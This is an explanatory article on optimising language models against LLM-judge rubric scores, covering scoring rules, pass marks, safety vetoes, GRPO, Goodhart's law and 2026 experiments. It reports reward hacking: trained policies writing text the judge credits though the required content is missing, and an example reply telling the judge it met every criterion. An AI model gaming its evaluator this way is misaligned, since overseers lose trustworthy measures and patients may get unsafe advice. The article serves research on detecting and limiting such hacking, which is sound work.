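# Optimising a model against an LLM judge's rubric: pass marks, safety gates and Goodhart's law

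## How does a rubric become a score that a model is trained on?

A rubric is a written list of criteria, often with weights, for scoring a piece of work. Each criterion is a single requirement, such as "names the correct dose", which the work normally either meets or fails. Developers of large language models (LLMs) now use rubrics to score their models' responses, and a second language model usually does the marking. This LLM judge, which some papers call a verifier, reads a response alongside the rubric and returns either a verdict on each criterion or one overall score. Developers then train a model to raise the score, or use it to pick the best of several responses or to decide whether a system is ready for release.

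The score being optimised is a proxy for the intended quality. Goodhart's law goes back to the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 article on British monetary policy, and Marilyn Strathern gave it its best-known form in 1997: once people turn a measure into a target, it stops measuring well. Machine-learning researchers call this problem reward hacking, where the proxy score rises while the intended quality stalls or falls. Rubric scores are vulnerable to it because the policy (the model in training) gets credit for anything that improves the judge's verdict, whether or not it improves the response.

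### Tasks without a checkable answer

A rubric is unnecessary when a program can check the answer. In mathematics a script compares the final result with the known one, in coding it runs a set of tests, and the model gets a reward of 1 or 0. A script can't check the answer to a question about a headache this way. The older workaround was a reward model, a network that learns from large numbers of human comparisons to predict which of two responses people prefer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, object that reward models tend to rely on superficial features such as length and formatting. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes rubrics as a way to get nearly verifiable criteria for prompts without a clearly verifiable answer, and dates the growth of such AI feedback in training to late 2024 and 2025. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A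 Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, add that people can read a rubric to see why a response got its score, and that developers can rewrite it as the model changes.

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, is the best-known rubric dataset and appears in much of the research on rubric training. It holds 5,000 health conversations. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries helped to develop it. They wrote about 48,000 criteria, each specific to one conversation and worth between −10 and +10 points. A GPT-4 judge checks a response against one criterion per call. Under its instructions, which *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) reprints, a response must meet every part of a criterion that has several parts, but it need not cover every item in a list of examples. For a criterion with negative points, "true" means that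 the response did the undesirable thing.

OpenAI built HealthBench to evaluate models, but Gunjal and colleagues used the same kind of rubric as the reward in training, which requires a rubric for every training prompt. They had about 20,000 prompts each in medicine and science, so they asked a language model to write the criteria. It was allowed 7 to 20 per prompt and wrote 7.5 on average. The model worked from a reference answer, a vetted good response to the same prompt. (In other set-ups, the judge compares new responses directly with the reference answer, which some papers call an anchor.) Each criterion carried one of four labels, which the researchers turned into weights: 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall, which marks a common mistake that the response should avoid.

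### From verdicts to one number

Take an invented case. A user who is on warfarin, a blood thinner, has had a headache for three days and asks whether to keep taking ibuprofen. The two drugs together raise the risk of serious bleeding. The rubric has four criteria:

- explains a likely cause of the headache (weight 3)
- names paracetamol as the usual alternative (weight 3)
- uses plain language (weight 1)
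- warns against combining ibuprofen with warfarin (weight 3, the safety criterion)

The policy now writes several responses to this one prompt. They differ because the model draws each word partly at random. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 per prompt; four are enough here. The judge goes through the criteria for each, and the usual way to combine its verdicts is a weighted sum:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

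Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the judge finds that the response meets it and 0 if not. Dividing by the total weight keeps the score between 0 and 1, so that scores are comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics.

| Response | Cause (3) | Alternative (3) | Plain language (1) | Warning (3) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete reply | yes | yes | yes | yes | 1.0 |
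| Reply without the warning | yes | yes | yes | no | 0.7 |
| Bare warning | no | no | yes | yes | 0.4 |
| Vague reply | no | no | yes | no | 0.1 |

The reply without the warning scores (3 + 3 + 1) / 10 = 0.7. Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and having it combine the criteria into one rating from 1 to 10.

Researchers score negative criteria in different ways. Suppose the safety criterion were "tells the user that the two drugs are safe together", worth −3 points, and that the reply without the warning and the vague reply both did this. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) give a response the points for avoiding a bad behaviour and divide by the sum of the weights' absolute values, which produces the same scores as in the table. HealthBench gives no points for avoiding it. It subtracts 3 points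 for the mistake and divides by the positive points only, which total 7 here, so the reply without the warning scores 4/7, or 0.57, and the vague reply scores −2/7, or −0.29.

Two papers describe different ways of handling that negative score. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), the official procedure averages the scores across conversations, then clips the average to the range from 0 to 1. The pseudocode in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) clips each response's score instead. If the four scores here came from four conversations, the benchmark result would be 0.36 with only the average clipped and 0.43 with each score clipped, because clipping each score raises the harmful answer's negative score to 0, the same as an answer that earns no points.

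These calculations assume that the judge's verdicts are correct, but judges make mistakes. A judge can accept a bad response (a false pass) or reject a good one (a false fail), and it can make the same errors on individual criteria. If the reply without the warning says "ask your pharmacist about your other medicines" and the judge treats that as the warning, the score rises from 0.7 to 1.0. Mahmoud and colleagues checked several judges against the majority vote of three stronger models. GPT-4o-mini, the cheap model that Gunjal and colleagues had used as their judge, agreed with the majority on 82.9% of medical verdicts and 75.8% of science verdicts. Its errors in science were mostly lenient. It credited a criterion that the majority rejected in 19.8% of verdicts, and rejected one that the majority credited in 4.4%.

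Mahmoud and colleagues also used the three stronger models to compute a reference score, a more trusted measure of the same responses that isn't used in training. They kept the same rubric and formula as for the proxy score and changed only the verdicts, so any gap between the two scores comes from the judge. The reference score isn't ground truth either, since the three models scored 79 to 81 out of 100 for agreement with human graders on macro-F1, an accuracy measure.

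### Three kinds of pass condition

A weighted sum lets a response make up for failing one criterion by meeting others. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes this as a defect, since extra criteria can offset failures on essential ones. Gunjal and colleagues publish a medical rubric for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis. One of its two Essential criteria requires the safe dose. A response that omits the dose but meets the other six criteria still scores 4.3 / 5.3, or 0.81, under their training weights, even though their instructions for writing rubrics describe a response without an Essential item as invalid.

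Developers therefore often add a gate, a condition that a response must meet before it can earn any credit, be accepted or be released. Gates take three common forms.

The developer sets a pass mark for the total score, and a response that reaches it counts as acceptable. With a pass mark of 0.6, the complete reply and the reply without the warning both pass, while the bare warning and the vague reply fail. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test for health assistants that talk to patients, sets a pass mark for each of its six rubrics. The judge scores a conversation from 1 to 5, guided by descriptions of what each score looks like (often called anchor text), and 3 is a pass. That pass mark was based partly on clinicians' assessment of the minimum acceptable standard. *PatientAgentBench* also lists critical errors that force a score of 1, however well the assistant did otherwise.

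**All criteria must pass.** In *AdvancedIF*, a Meta project on following complicated instructions, He, Li and colleagues (2025) give a reward of 1 if the judge answers yes on every criterion and 0 otherwise. Weights are not used, so only the complete reply gets a reward, and failing on plain language lowers the score as much as failing on the warning. For comparison, they also tried a fractional reward, which is the share of criteria met, and a hybrid that averages the fractional and all-or-nothing rewards. The reply without the warning would get 0.75 from the fractional reward and 0.375 from the hybrid.

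**A veto on one criterion.** A veto is a gate on a single criterion whose failure removes the credit earned on all the others. The formula multiplies the weighted sum by the verdict on that criterion:

$$r_{\text{veto}} = r \times c_{\text{safety}}$$

The complete reply still scores 1.0 and the bare warning still scores 0.4, but the reply without the warning falls from 0.7 to 0 and the vague reply falls from 0.1 to 0. *CARE* (2026) uses this product with several veto criteria, all aimed at reward hacking, so failing any one of them gives a score of zero. The gate in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* works on criteria that allow partial credit. It cancels the content reward if one Essential criterion scores below 0.5 or if the response only partly satisfies two Essential criteria.

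### From the number to a changed model

The last step adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Much of the work on rubric training does this with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An earlier standard method, PPO, trains a separate model, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate what reward to expect. GRPO does without it. The method scores a group of responses to the same prompt and takes the group's own average as the expectation. Each response then gets an advantage:

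$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

$G$ is the number of responses in the group and std is the standard deviation of their rewards. Every token (word or piece of a word) in a response is assigned that response's advantage. The update makes those tokens more likely in that context if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A cap limits how far one update can move the policy, and a penalty keeps the policy from moving far from a reference copy of itself, though some later variants drop the penalty.

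In the headache example, the weighted scores average 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.34. The table shows the reward under each rule, with the advantage in brackets.

| Response | Weighted sum | Cut-off at 0.6 | All criteria | Veto on the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete reply | 1.0 (+1.34) | 1 (+1.00) | 1 (+1.73) | 1.0 (+1.59) |
| Reply without the warning | 0.7 (+0.45) | 1 (+1.00) | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−0.86) |
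| Bare warning | 0.4 (−0.45) | 0 (−1.00) | 0 (−0.58) | 0.4 (+0.12) |
| Vague reply | 0.1 (−1.34) | 0 (−1.00) | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−0.86) |

Under the weighted sum, training reinforces the reply that omits the warning and discourages the bare warning. The cut-off does both more strongly, and it reinforces the reply without the warning exactly as much as the complete one. The veto discourages the reply without the warning and reinforces the bare warning. One made-up group can't show which rule trains a better model, and the signs depend on the other replies in the group. If the other three had all been complete, the reply without the warning would have had a negative advantage under the weighted sum too.

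If all responses in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which trains on questions with checkable answers, keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong response. With rubrics, a rule that requires a response to meet every criterion produces groups with identical rewards when the prompt is so hard that no response passes. A saturated gate, one that almost every current response passes, also produces such groups if the reward is pass or fail.

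Gunjal and colleagues ran this loop for 300 steps on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Their best variant outperformed training with a judge that rated responses from 1 to 10 without a rubric. The relative gains were up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the HealthBench evaluation, so some of the 31% gain may come from the model fitting that judge better. The 7% gain is harder to explain that way, because GPQA-Diamond is scored on which option the model chooses rather than on a judge's rating.

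The loop has also become cheap to run. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a training run on 402 prompts, with a fifth held back for validation. Each prompt had about seven expert-written criteria, and responses were sampled in groups of eight. The judge cost around $12 for 50 training steps. Perfect scores on the 81 validation prompts rose from 21 to 30, and responses became a third shorter, which at least rules out padding as the cause of the gain. The average training score peaked in the third of five passes through the data and then declined.

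### Training, selecting and releasing

Training on a score changes the policy, and thousands of small updates can add up to habits that no single response would reveal. In best-of-n selection, the policy stays the same, and a developer samples n responses, has the judge score them and delivers the top one. If the sample includes the complete reply, all three scoring rules select it. If it doesn't, the weighted sum selects the reply that lacks the warning, the veto selects the bare warning, and no response passes the all-criteria rule. The optimisation pressure on the score depends mainly on n, because a larger sample is more likely to include a response that the judge overrates.

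To decide whether to release a system, the developer runs it on a set of test prompts, combines the scores and compares the result with a pass mark. A single decision doesn't change the system's responses, but a developer who keeps adjusting and retesting the system until it passes is optimising it against the score. The choice of what to combine matters because an average can hide failures. The four headache replies average 0.55, even though half of them omit the warning. Requiring a minimum share of replies to contain the warning would catch this. HealthBench results have the same problem on a larger scale. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that leading models doubled their average scores within a year, while worst-case performance was still a third lower.

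## What does a pass mark add to Goodhart's law?

Goodhart originally claimed in 1975 that any statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", which doesn't explain the cause. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four causes, all of which can affect a rubric score. The same causes operate when there is a pass mark, but the pass mark changes which improvements earn a reward and which of the judge's mistakes matter. It can reduce or increase reward hacking, depending on where the cut-off lies and how reliable the judge is there.

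### Four ways for a score to part from its goal

**Regressional Goodhart** comes from noise. Manheim and Garrabrant model the score as the goal plus a random error, $M = G + \varepsilon$, so a response with a very high score probably owes part of it to luck. If a judge misreads criteria at random and a developer picks the best of 16 equally good replies about warfarin, the winner is the reply with the luckiest verdicts. No imperfect measure escapes this, but the damage is limited. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected quality of a response with score $m$ when quality and error are independent and normally distributed:

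$$E[G \mid M = m] = E[G] + (m - E[M])\,\frac{\text{Var}(G)}{\text{Var}(G) + \text{Var}(\varepsilon)}$$

If the errors are normally distributed with a third of the variance of quality, a reply that scores one point above average is 0.75 points better on average. Such errors shrink the gains but never reverse them. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if very large errors are common enough (a power law with a thicker tail than quality has), the relationship between score and quality turns negative among the top scores. This result doesn't apply directly to rubric scores, because they can't go above 1. The nearest equivalent would be a rare phrase that makes the judge credit every criterion at once.

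**Extremal Goodhart** happens when optimisation pushes responses outside the range in which the score tracked quality. Among ordinary replies, one with more warnings is usually safer. A trained policy might write thirty warnings per reply and bury the one about warfarin in the middle, so that the patient misses it even though the judge finds it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. A developer can estimate a judge's noise from ordinary responses, but an extremal failure appears only after the optimisation has produced unusual ones.

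**Causal Goodhart** comes from optimising a sign of quality instead of its cause. Suppose writers who spot the warfarin interaction often mention blood tests, so a rubric author adds "mentions blood tests" as a criterion. The policy can learn to mention blood tests everywhere without getting better at spotting interactions.

**Adversarial Goodhart** requires a second agent whose goals differ from those of whoever set the measure. An example would be a reply with a line telling the judge that it has met every criterion. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe "cobra effects", named after a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. In these cases the incentive itself gives the agent a reason to raise the measure, much as a training reward does. Gao and colleagues considered their own models too weak for adversarial strategies, and warned that their results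 might not hold for models capable of them.

### How quality rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues measured how these effects build up as optimisation continues. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement and called its output the gold score. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they optimised against each proxy while tracking the gold score.

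They plotted the gold score against the distance from the starting policy. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two policies assign the same probabilities to every response and grows as they diverge. For best-of-n selection it is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 1.2 for n = 8 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the gold scores followed two curves:

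$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ describes the early gains and $\beta$ the later losses, and each method has its own values for both. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The curve for reinforcement learning (RL) peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000.

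Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$, so the decline was slower. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at about the same distance. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance. It only made the policy stop moving away from its starting point sooner, much like early stopping, though Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their settings. They attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, because normally distributed noise could not have produced it.

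The pattern also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the RL formula to methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the number of preference pairs but found no explicit law for its effect. Their gold score is itself a model's output, so the curves don't measure any gap between that model and what people want. Unlike a rubric score, which stops at 1, a reward model's score has no maximum.

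### Errors among the best responses do the most harm

A judge can be wrong about poor responses or about good ones, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, show that the second kind of error matters far more. They start from a standard result. If training maximises the reward $r$ minus a KL penalty of strength $\tau$, the best possible policy is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\tau}$$

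where $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting policy's probability of writing response $y$. A weak penalty (small $\tau$) means strong optimisation. At $\tau = 0.1$, a response scoring 1 gains a factor of about 22,000 over one scoring 0, but only 2.7 over one scoring 0.9.

Their theorem assumes that true quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 over the starting policy's responses, so that quality is simply a percentile rank. The judge may put responses in the wrong order, but its scores must also be spread evenly. Let $f$ be the function that turns true quality into the judge's score. The KL distance then depends only on $\tau$, and the average true quality after training is

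$$\frac{\int_0^1 f^{-1}(u)\, e^{u/\tau}\, du}{\tau\,(e^{1/\tau} - 1)}$$

The term $f^{-1}(u)$ is the true quality of responses that the judge scores $u$. Its weight grows exponentially with the score, so mistakes at high scores dominate the result. The table applies the formula to three imaginary judges. One ranks all responses correctly, one reverses the order of the worse half, and one reverses the order of the better half.

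| Penalty $\tau$ | KL distance | All correct | Worse half reversed | Better half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.01 | 3.61 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.51 |

Errors in the worse half barely matter, but those in the better half produce the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues observed, with strong optimisation removing nearly all of the gain. In similar calculations, Zhang and colleagues found that a judge that ranked only the top tenth correctly gave close to the best possible performance at moderate distances.

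They then tested whether training improves when rubrics are better at telling good responses apart. GPT-4.1 wrote a first rubric from each prompt alone. It then compared two responses, identified what distinguished them and revised the rubric. The pairs came from a good model (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) or a better one (Gemini 2.5 Pro). In the last two versions, GPT-4.1 repeated this with four pairs, and in the final version these came from a more varied group of strong models. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on the weighted sum of verdicts from GPT-4.1-mini, without a pass mark. The first two columns below give results for the health domain. The win rate is against Qwen3-8B, with GPT-4.1 choosing the winner. The last two columns show how often scoring with the rubric favoured the same response as GPT-4.1 did, for pairs from a stronger and a weaker model.

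| Rubric | Win rate | HealthBench | Agreement, stronger pairs | Agreement, weaker pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 21.7% | 0.300 | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One good pair | 22.4% | 0.291 | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One great pair | 26.5% | 0.316 | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four great pairs | 31.4% | 0.335 | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four great, diverse pairs | 34.4% | 0.351 | 47.9% | 69.8% |

The comparison between one good pair and one great pair fits the theorem best. The great pair helped more with strong responses and less with weak ones, and training produced a better policy. Agreement on strong responses can't fully explain the results, though, because the diverse pairs gave the best policy despite slightly lower agreement than the four great pairs. In longer runs, the policies trained on the first version or on a single pair peaked early and then declined quickly. The diverse rubrics delayed the decline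 but didn't prevent it. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and picked the winners, so the win rates may partly reflect its own preferences. The diverse rubrics also did better on HealthBench, whose criteria come from physicians.

The agreement figures on strong responses are below 50% partly because Zhang and colleagues counted ties as errors. Good responses often meet the same criteria and so get the same score. A pass mark creates such ties by design, because all responses that reach it count equally.

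### What a cut-off rewards

With a pass mark $c$, the reward becomes a step:

$$r_{\text{pass}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } r \ge c \\ 0 & \text{if } r < c \end{cases}$$

A pass mark rewards an improvement only if it turns a fail into a pass. In the headache example, plain language is worth 1 point and the other three criteria are worth 3 each. With a pass mark of 0.6, a reply passes if it meets at least two of the three-point criteria and fails otherwise. Plain language never changes the result, so it goes unrewarded even though it carries a tenth of the rubric's points.

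With a pass mark, the value of the warning depends on the rest of the reply. Under the weighted sum, it always adds 0.3. Under the pass mark, it changes the result only if the reply meets exactly one of the other two three-point criteria. A reply that meets both passes without the warning, and one that meets neither fails even with it. If the policy meets each of those two criteria independently with probability $q$, the warning changes the result with probability $2q(1-q)$, which is 0.5 when $q$ is 0.5 and 0.18 when $q$ is 0.9. Training therefore rewards the safety warning less as the policy gets better at explaining causes and naming alternatives. The rubric's author may not have intended this, since the weights still give the warning 30% of the points.

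A pass mark also changes how the judge's mistakes affect reward. If a judge wrongly credits each unmet criterion with probability 0.2, the bare warning's average reward under the weighted sum rises from 0.40 to 0.52. Under the pass mark, the bare warning needs only one such mistake to pass, so its average reward rises from 0 to 0.36. The vague reply needs two mistakes and passes about 10% of the time. Mistakes on the reply without the warning have no effect unless the judge wrongly denies it a three-point criterion.

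These mistakes smooth the step a little. Adding the warning to a vague reply raises its chance of passing from 10% to 36%, so the policy gets some reward for improving even below the cut-off. In this example, though, all of that reward comes from false passes.

### When a group of responses carries a signal

Under GRPO, a pass-or-fail reward teaches the policy something only if a group is mixed, with at least one pass and one fail. If each response passes with probability $p$, independently of the others, a group of $G$ responses is mixed with probability

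$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

| Pass probability | Mixed groups, G = 8 | Mixed groups, G = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 0.8 | 83% | 97% |
| 0.9 | 57% | 81% |
| 0.99 | 8% | 15% |
| 0.999 | 0.8% | 1.6% |

The formula is symmetric, so a prompt with a 1% pass rate produces as few mixed groups as one with a 99% pass rate. Training therefore concentrates on prompts of middling difficulty. The pass rate for the whole dataset can hide a lack of mixed groups, since an overall rate of 50% might come entirely from prompts that the policy always passes and prompts that it always fails.

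A weighted sum avoids many of these ties. Suppose half of a group's replies are complete and the other half omit the warning. The complete replies score 1.0 and the others score 0.7, so training favours the complete ones. With a pass mark of 0.6, all the replies pass and get the same reward, so training doesn't favour those that include the warning.

When a mixed group does occur at a very high or very low pass rate, the one response that differs from the rest has a large effect. Dividing by the standard deviation gives a single failure among eight responses an advantage of −2.65 and each of the seven passes +0.38, while a single pass among eight gets +2.65. On a hard prompt, one false pass can therefore strongly reinforce whatever misled the judge. At a 99% pass rate, the danger is a false fail. If 0.5% of responses are bad and the judge rejects all of them and 0.5% of the good ones, about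 half of the strongest corrections push the policy away from a good response.

### Schools and hospitals under targets

Researchers have studied how people respond to pass marks. Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, examined test scores in Chicago's public schools after two reforms, the district's own in 1996 and the federal No Child Left Behind Act in 2002, made schools accountable for how many pupils reached a set standard. After both reforms, reading and mathematics scores rose noticeably for pupils in the middle of the range but not for the lowest-achieving pupils. This pattern would be expected if teachers concentrated on pupils they could help reach the standard, although test scores don't directly measure how teachers spent their time.

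From 2001 the government published star ratings for hospitals and other organisations in the English health service, based on about 50 kinds of targets. Managers with poor results risked losing their jobs. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, describe how a threshold can put pressure on organisations below the target to improve, but can also give those above it a reason to let their performance slip back towards it.

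Reported performance improved a great deal. Since 1996, ambulance services had had a target of reaching 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some managed only 40%. After the target became a key part of the star ratings in 2002–03, even the worst service reached nearly 70%. Long waits for planned hospital admission almost disappeared in England. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings, between 10% and 22% of patients on the waiting lists in March 2003 had waited more than a year.

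Some of the ambulance figures were false. Inspectors found evidence that a third of the services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes, and the distribution of times in such services had a spike at exactly eight. There were also strong allegations that some services moved depots from the countryside to towns, which would help them reach 75% but make rural patients wait longer. The distribution of waiting times in emergency departments also peaked at the four-hour target, though less sharply. Official figures for 2004–05 put 96% of patients within four hours, compared with 77% in a survey of patients. Bevan and Hood conclude that without a systematic audit nobody could tell how much of the improvement was real.

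The Chicago pupils are the closest parallel to training. A prompt that the policy almost never passes provides few mixed groups, just as pupils far below the standard were unlikely to raise a school's pass count. But in training, the arithmetic of the groups determines where the effort goes, not a choice by the policy. Training also uses one set of model weights for every prompt, so practice on middling prompts may help with hard ones, whereas an hour that a teacher spends with one pupil is lost to the others.

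Bevan and Hood's second effect, in which good performers let their performance fall to the target, should be weaker in training. Hospitals save money and staff time by doing no more than the target requires, but a policy gains nothing from writing a worse reply unless the reward also penalises length or the KL penalty pulls the policy back towards a worse starting point. The quality of its replies may still drift above the cut-off, because the reward no longer corrects it there.

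Ambulance managers also knew the target and could alter the records, whereas a policy in training normally has no access to the pass mark or the judge's records. A developer who has to get a system past a release threshold is more like the managers.

### Why a pass mark can limit overoptimisation

A pass mark gives no reward for raising the score of a response that already passes. This helps if the highest scores are the least trustworthy. In the formula for the best possible policy, a reward of 0 or 1 multiplies the odds of every passing response relative to every failing one by the same factor, $e^{1/\tau}$, and leaves the odds among passing responses unchanged. Even the strongest optimisation therefore only removes the failing responses. Manheim and Garrabrant's formal model uses this kind of selection, with a regulator that permits everything scoring at least $c$.

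Under strong optimisation, a pass mark of 0.5 leads to an average quality of 0.75 with each of the three imaginary judges, because all three place the same responses in the better half and the pass mark ignores how they rank responses within it. Adding the pass mark raises average quality from 0.51 to 0.75 with the judge that ranks the better half in reverse order, but lowers it from 0.99 to 0.75 with the accurate judge.

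A pass mark also limits how far the policy has to move. If the starting policy passes with probability $p_0$, the best possible policy is never further away than a KL distance of $\log(1/p_0)$. This limit is 0.69 for a starting pass rate of 50%, slightly more than the distance from choosing the best of 4 responses. It rises to 2.3 for a pass rate of 10% and 4.6 for 1%, where the equivalent is choosing the best of about 270. A very high pass mark, or a rule that every criterion must be met, therefore removes much of this protection. It also relies on the judge at the top of the scale, where Zhang and colleagues found that errors do most harm.

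The result then depends on which responses pass. Suppose 10% of the starting policy's responses are good and pass, 10% are bad but pass anyway, and the rest fail. After strong optimisation, half of all responses are false passes, because the pass mark doesn't change the ratio of good passes to false ones. Actual training could produce more false passes than this idealised case, since a misleading phrase that works on every prompt may be easier to learn than good medical advice.

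The loss of signal at high pass rates also has a benefit. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acted like early stopping, and a pass mark has a similar effect on each prompt separately. Once 99% of the responses to a prompt pass, only 8% of groups of eight responses still change the policy, while groups from harder prompts continue to change it. However, the stopping point depends on the judge's verdicts, so training stops just as readily when the judge passes responses that should fail.

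Neither Gao and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested a reward with a pass mark, so this case rests on calculation. The calculation also suggests that the benefit comes from the flat part of the step above the cut-off, not the flat part below it. A developer could keep only the upper flat part by using the weighted score up to the pass mark and capping it there, $\min(r, c)$. In the headache example, this would reward the bare warning more than the vague reply even with a perfect judge, but it would still give the complete reply and the reply without the warning the same 0.6.

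## What do models trained on rubric scores learn to do?

In experiments published in 2026, models trained on rubric scores often learned to write text that the judge credits even though the required content is missing. Their answers also grew much longer, because most criteria reward a response for including something. Some models really improved early in training, and how long the improvement lasted depended heavily on the judge. The main experiments used a rubric score without a pass mark, so they show the effect of the score alone.

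### Training with a weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in four separate runs. Two used about 12,500 medical prompts and two used about 19,800 science prompts. In each pair, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and the other used a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The strong judge matched the majority of the three-model reference panel on 92% of verdicts in both domains, but it costs much more to run, which is partly why developers still use weak judges.

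Every 25 steps, the panel (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the policy's responses to 300 test prompts per domain. Mahmoud and colleagues wanted to know how much of each new gain was undeserved, so they looked only at newly credited criteria, meaning those that the training judge credits now but didn't credit at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the share of these that the whole panel rejects:

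$$E_t = \frac{\sum_{c \in A_t \cap B_t} w_c}{\sum_{c \in A_t} w_c}$$

Here $A_t$ is the set of criteria newly credited at checkpoint $t$ across all the test prompts, $B_t$ is the set that all three panel models reject, and $w_c$ is the weight of criterion $c$. If newly credited criteria are worth 100 points and the panel unanimously rejects 40 points' worth, the rate is 40%. The measure is conservative because a credit that only two panel models reject doesn't count as rejected.

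| Training judge | Domain | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rate alone can mislead, because it can rise even if the policy learns no new tricks. The judge newly credits some unmet criteria only because its verdict happens to change. Suppose these chance changes add 20 points between each checkpoint and the next. If real improvements add another 30 points, the rate is 40%, but if they fall to 10 points, the rate rises to 67%.

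The scores are better evidence. In the medical run with the weak judge, the reference score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and fell to 0.36 by step 450. GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising almost to the end. Accidental changes of verdict can't explain that rise, since they would lower the score as often as they raised it. On HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the same policy rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of its best gain but finishing well above where it started. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and stayed close to that.

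Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak judge on models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. These reached higher reference scores, but the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. The problem therefore isn't specific to the 7-billion-parameter model, though even the largest policy is small compared with frontier models. Each configuration was trained only once, so it is unknown how much the results would vary with the random seed. They also propose the self-internalisation gap, a warning sign that needs no panel and is meant to help tell real gains from false ones.

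Some of the 15–28% of new credits that the panel rejected in the strong-judge runs may be the panel's own mistakes. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with medical and science experts, GPT-OSS-120B scored about 80 out of 100 on macro-F1, no worse than the panel members. GPT-4o-mini scored only a few points lower, 76 in medicine and 75 in science, but the runs with this judge produced about seven times as many undeserved credits. A judge's accuracy on ordinary responses is apparently a poor guide to how accurate it will stay during training.

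### How responses earn undeserved credit

Across the four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the judge's and the panel's explanations and wrote one sentence on why the judge had been wrong. These reasons fell into three groups of similar size. The examples below are invented and use the patient on warfarin who asks about ibuprofen.

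| Error | Share of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The judge accepts part of a criterion as the whole | 36.0% | The criterion requires a warning against combining the drugs and an explanation of the bleeding risk. The reply gives only the warning. |
| The judge treats implied content as stated | 34.6% | The criterion requires the reply to name paracetamol. The reply recommends "a painkiller that suits your other medicines". |
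| The judge accepts a loose match | 29.4% | The criterion requires a warning about ibuprofen with warfarin. The reply warns that ibuprofen can upset the stomach. |

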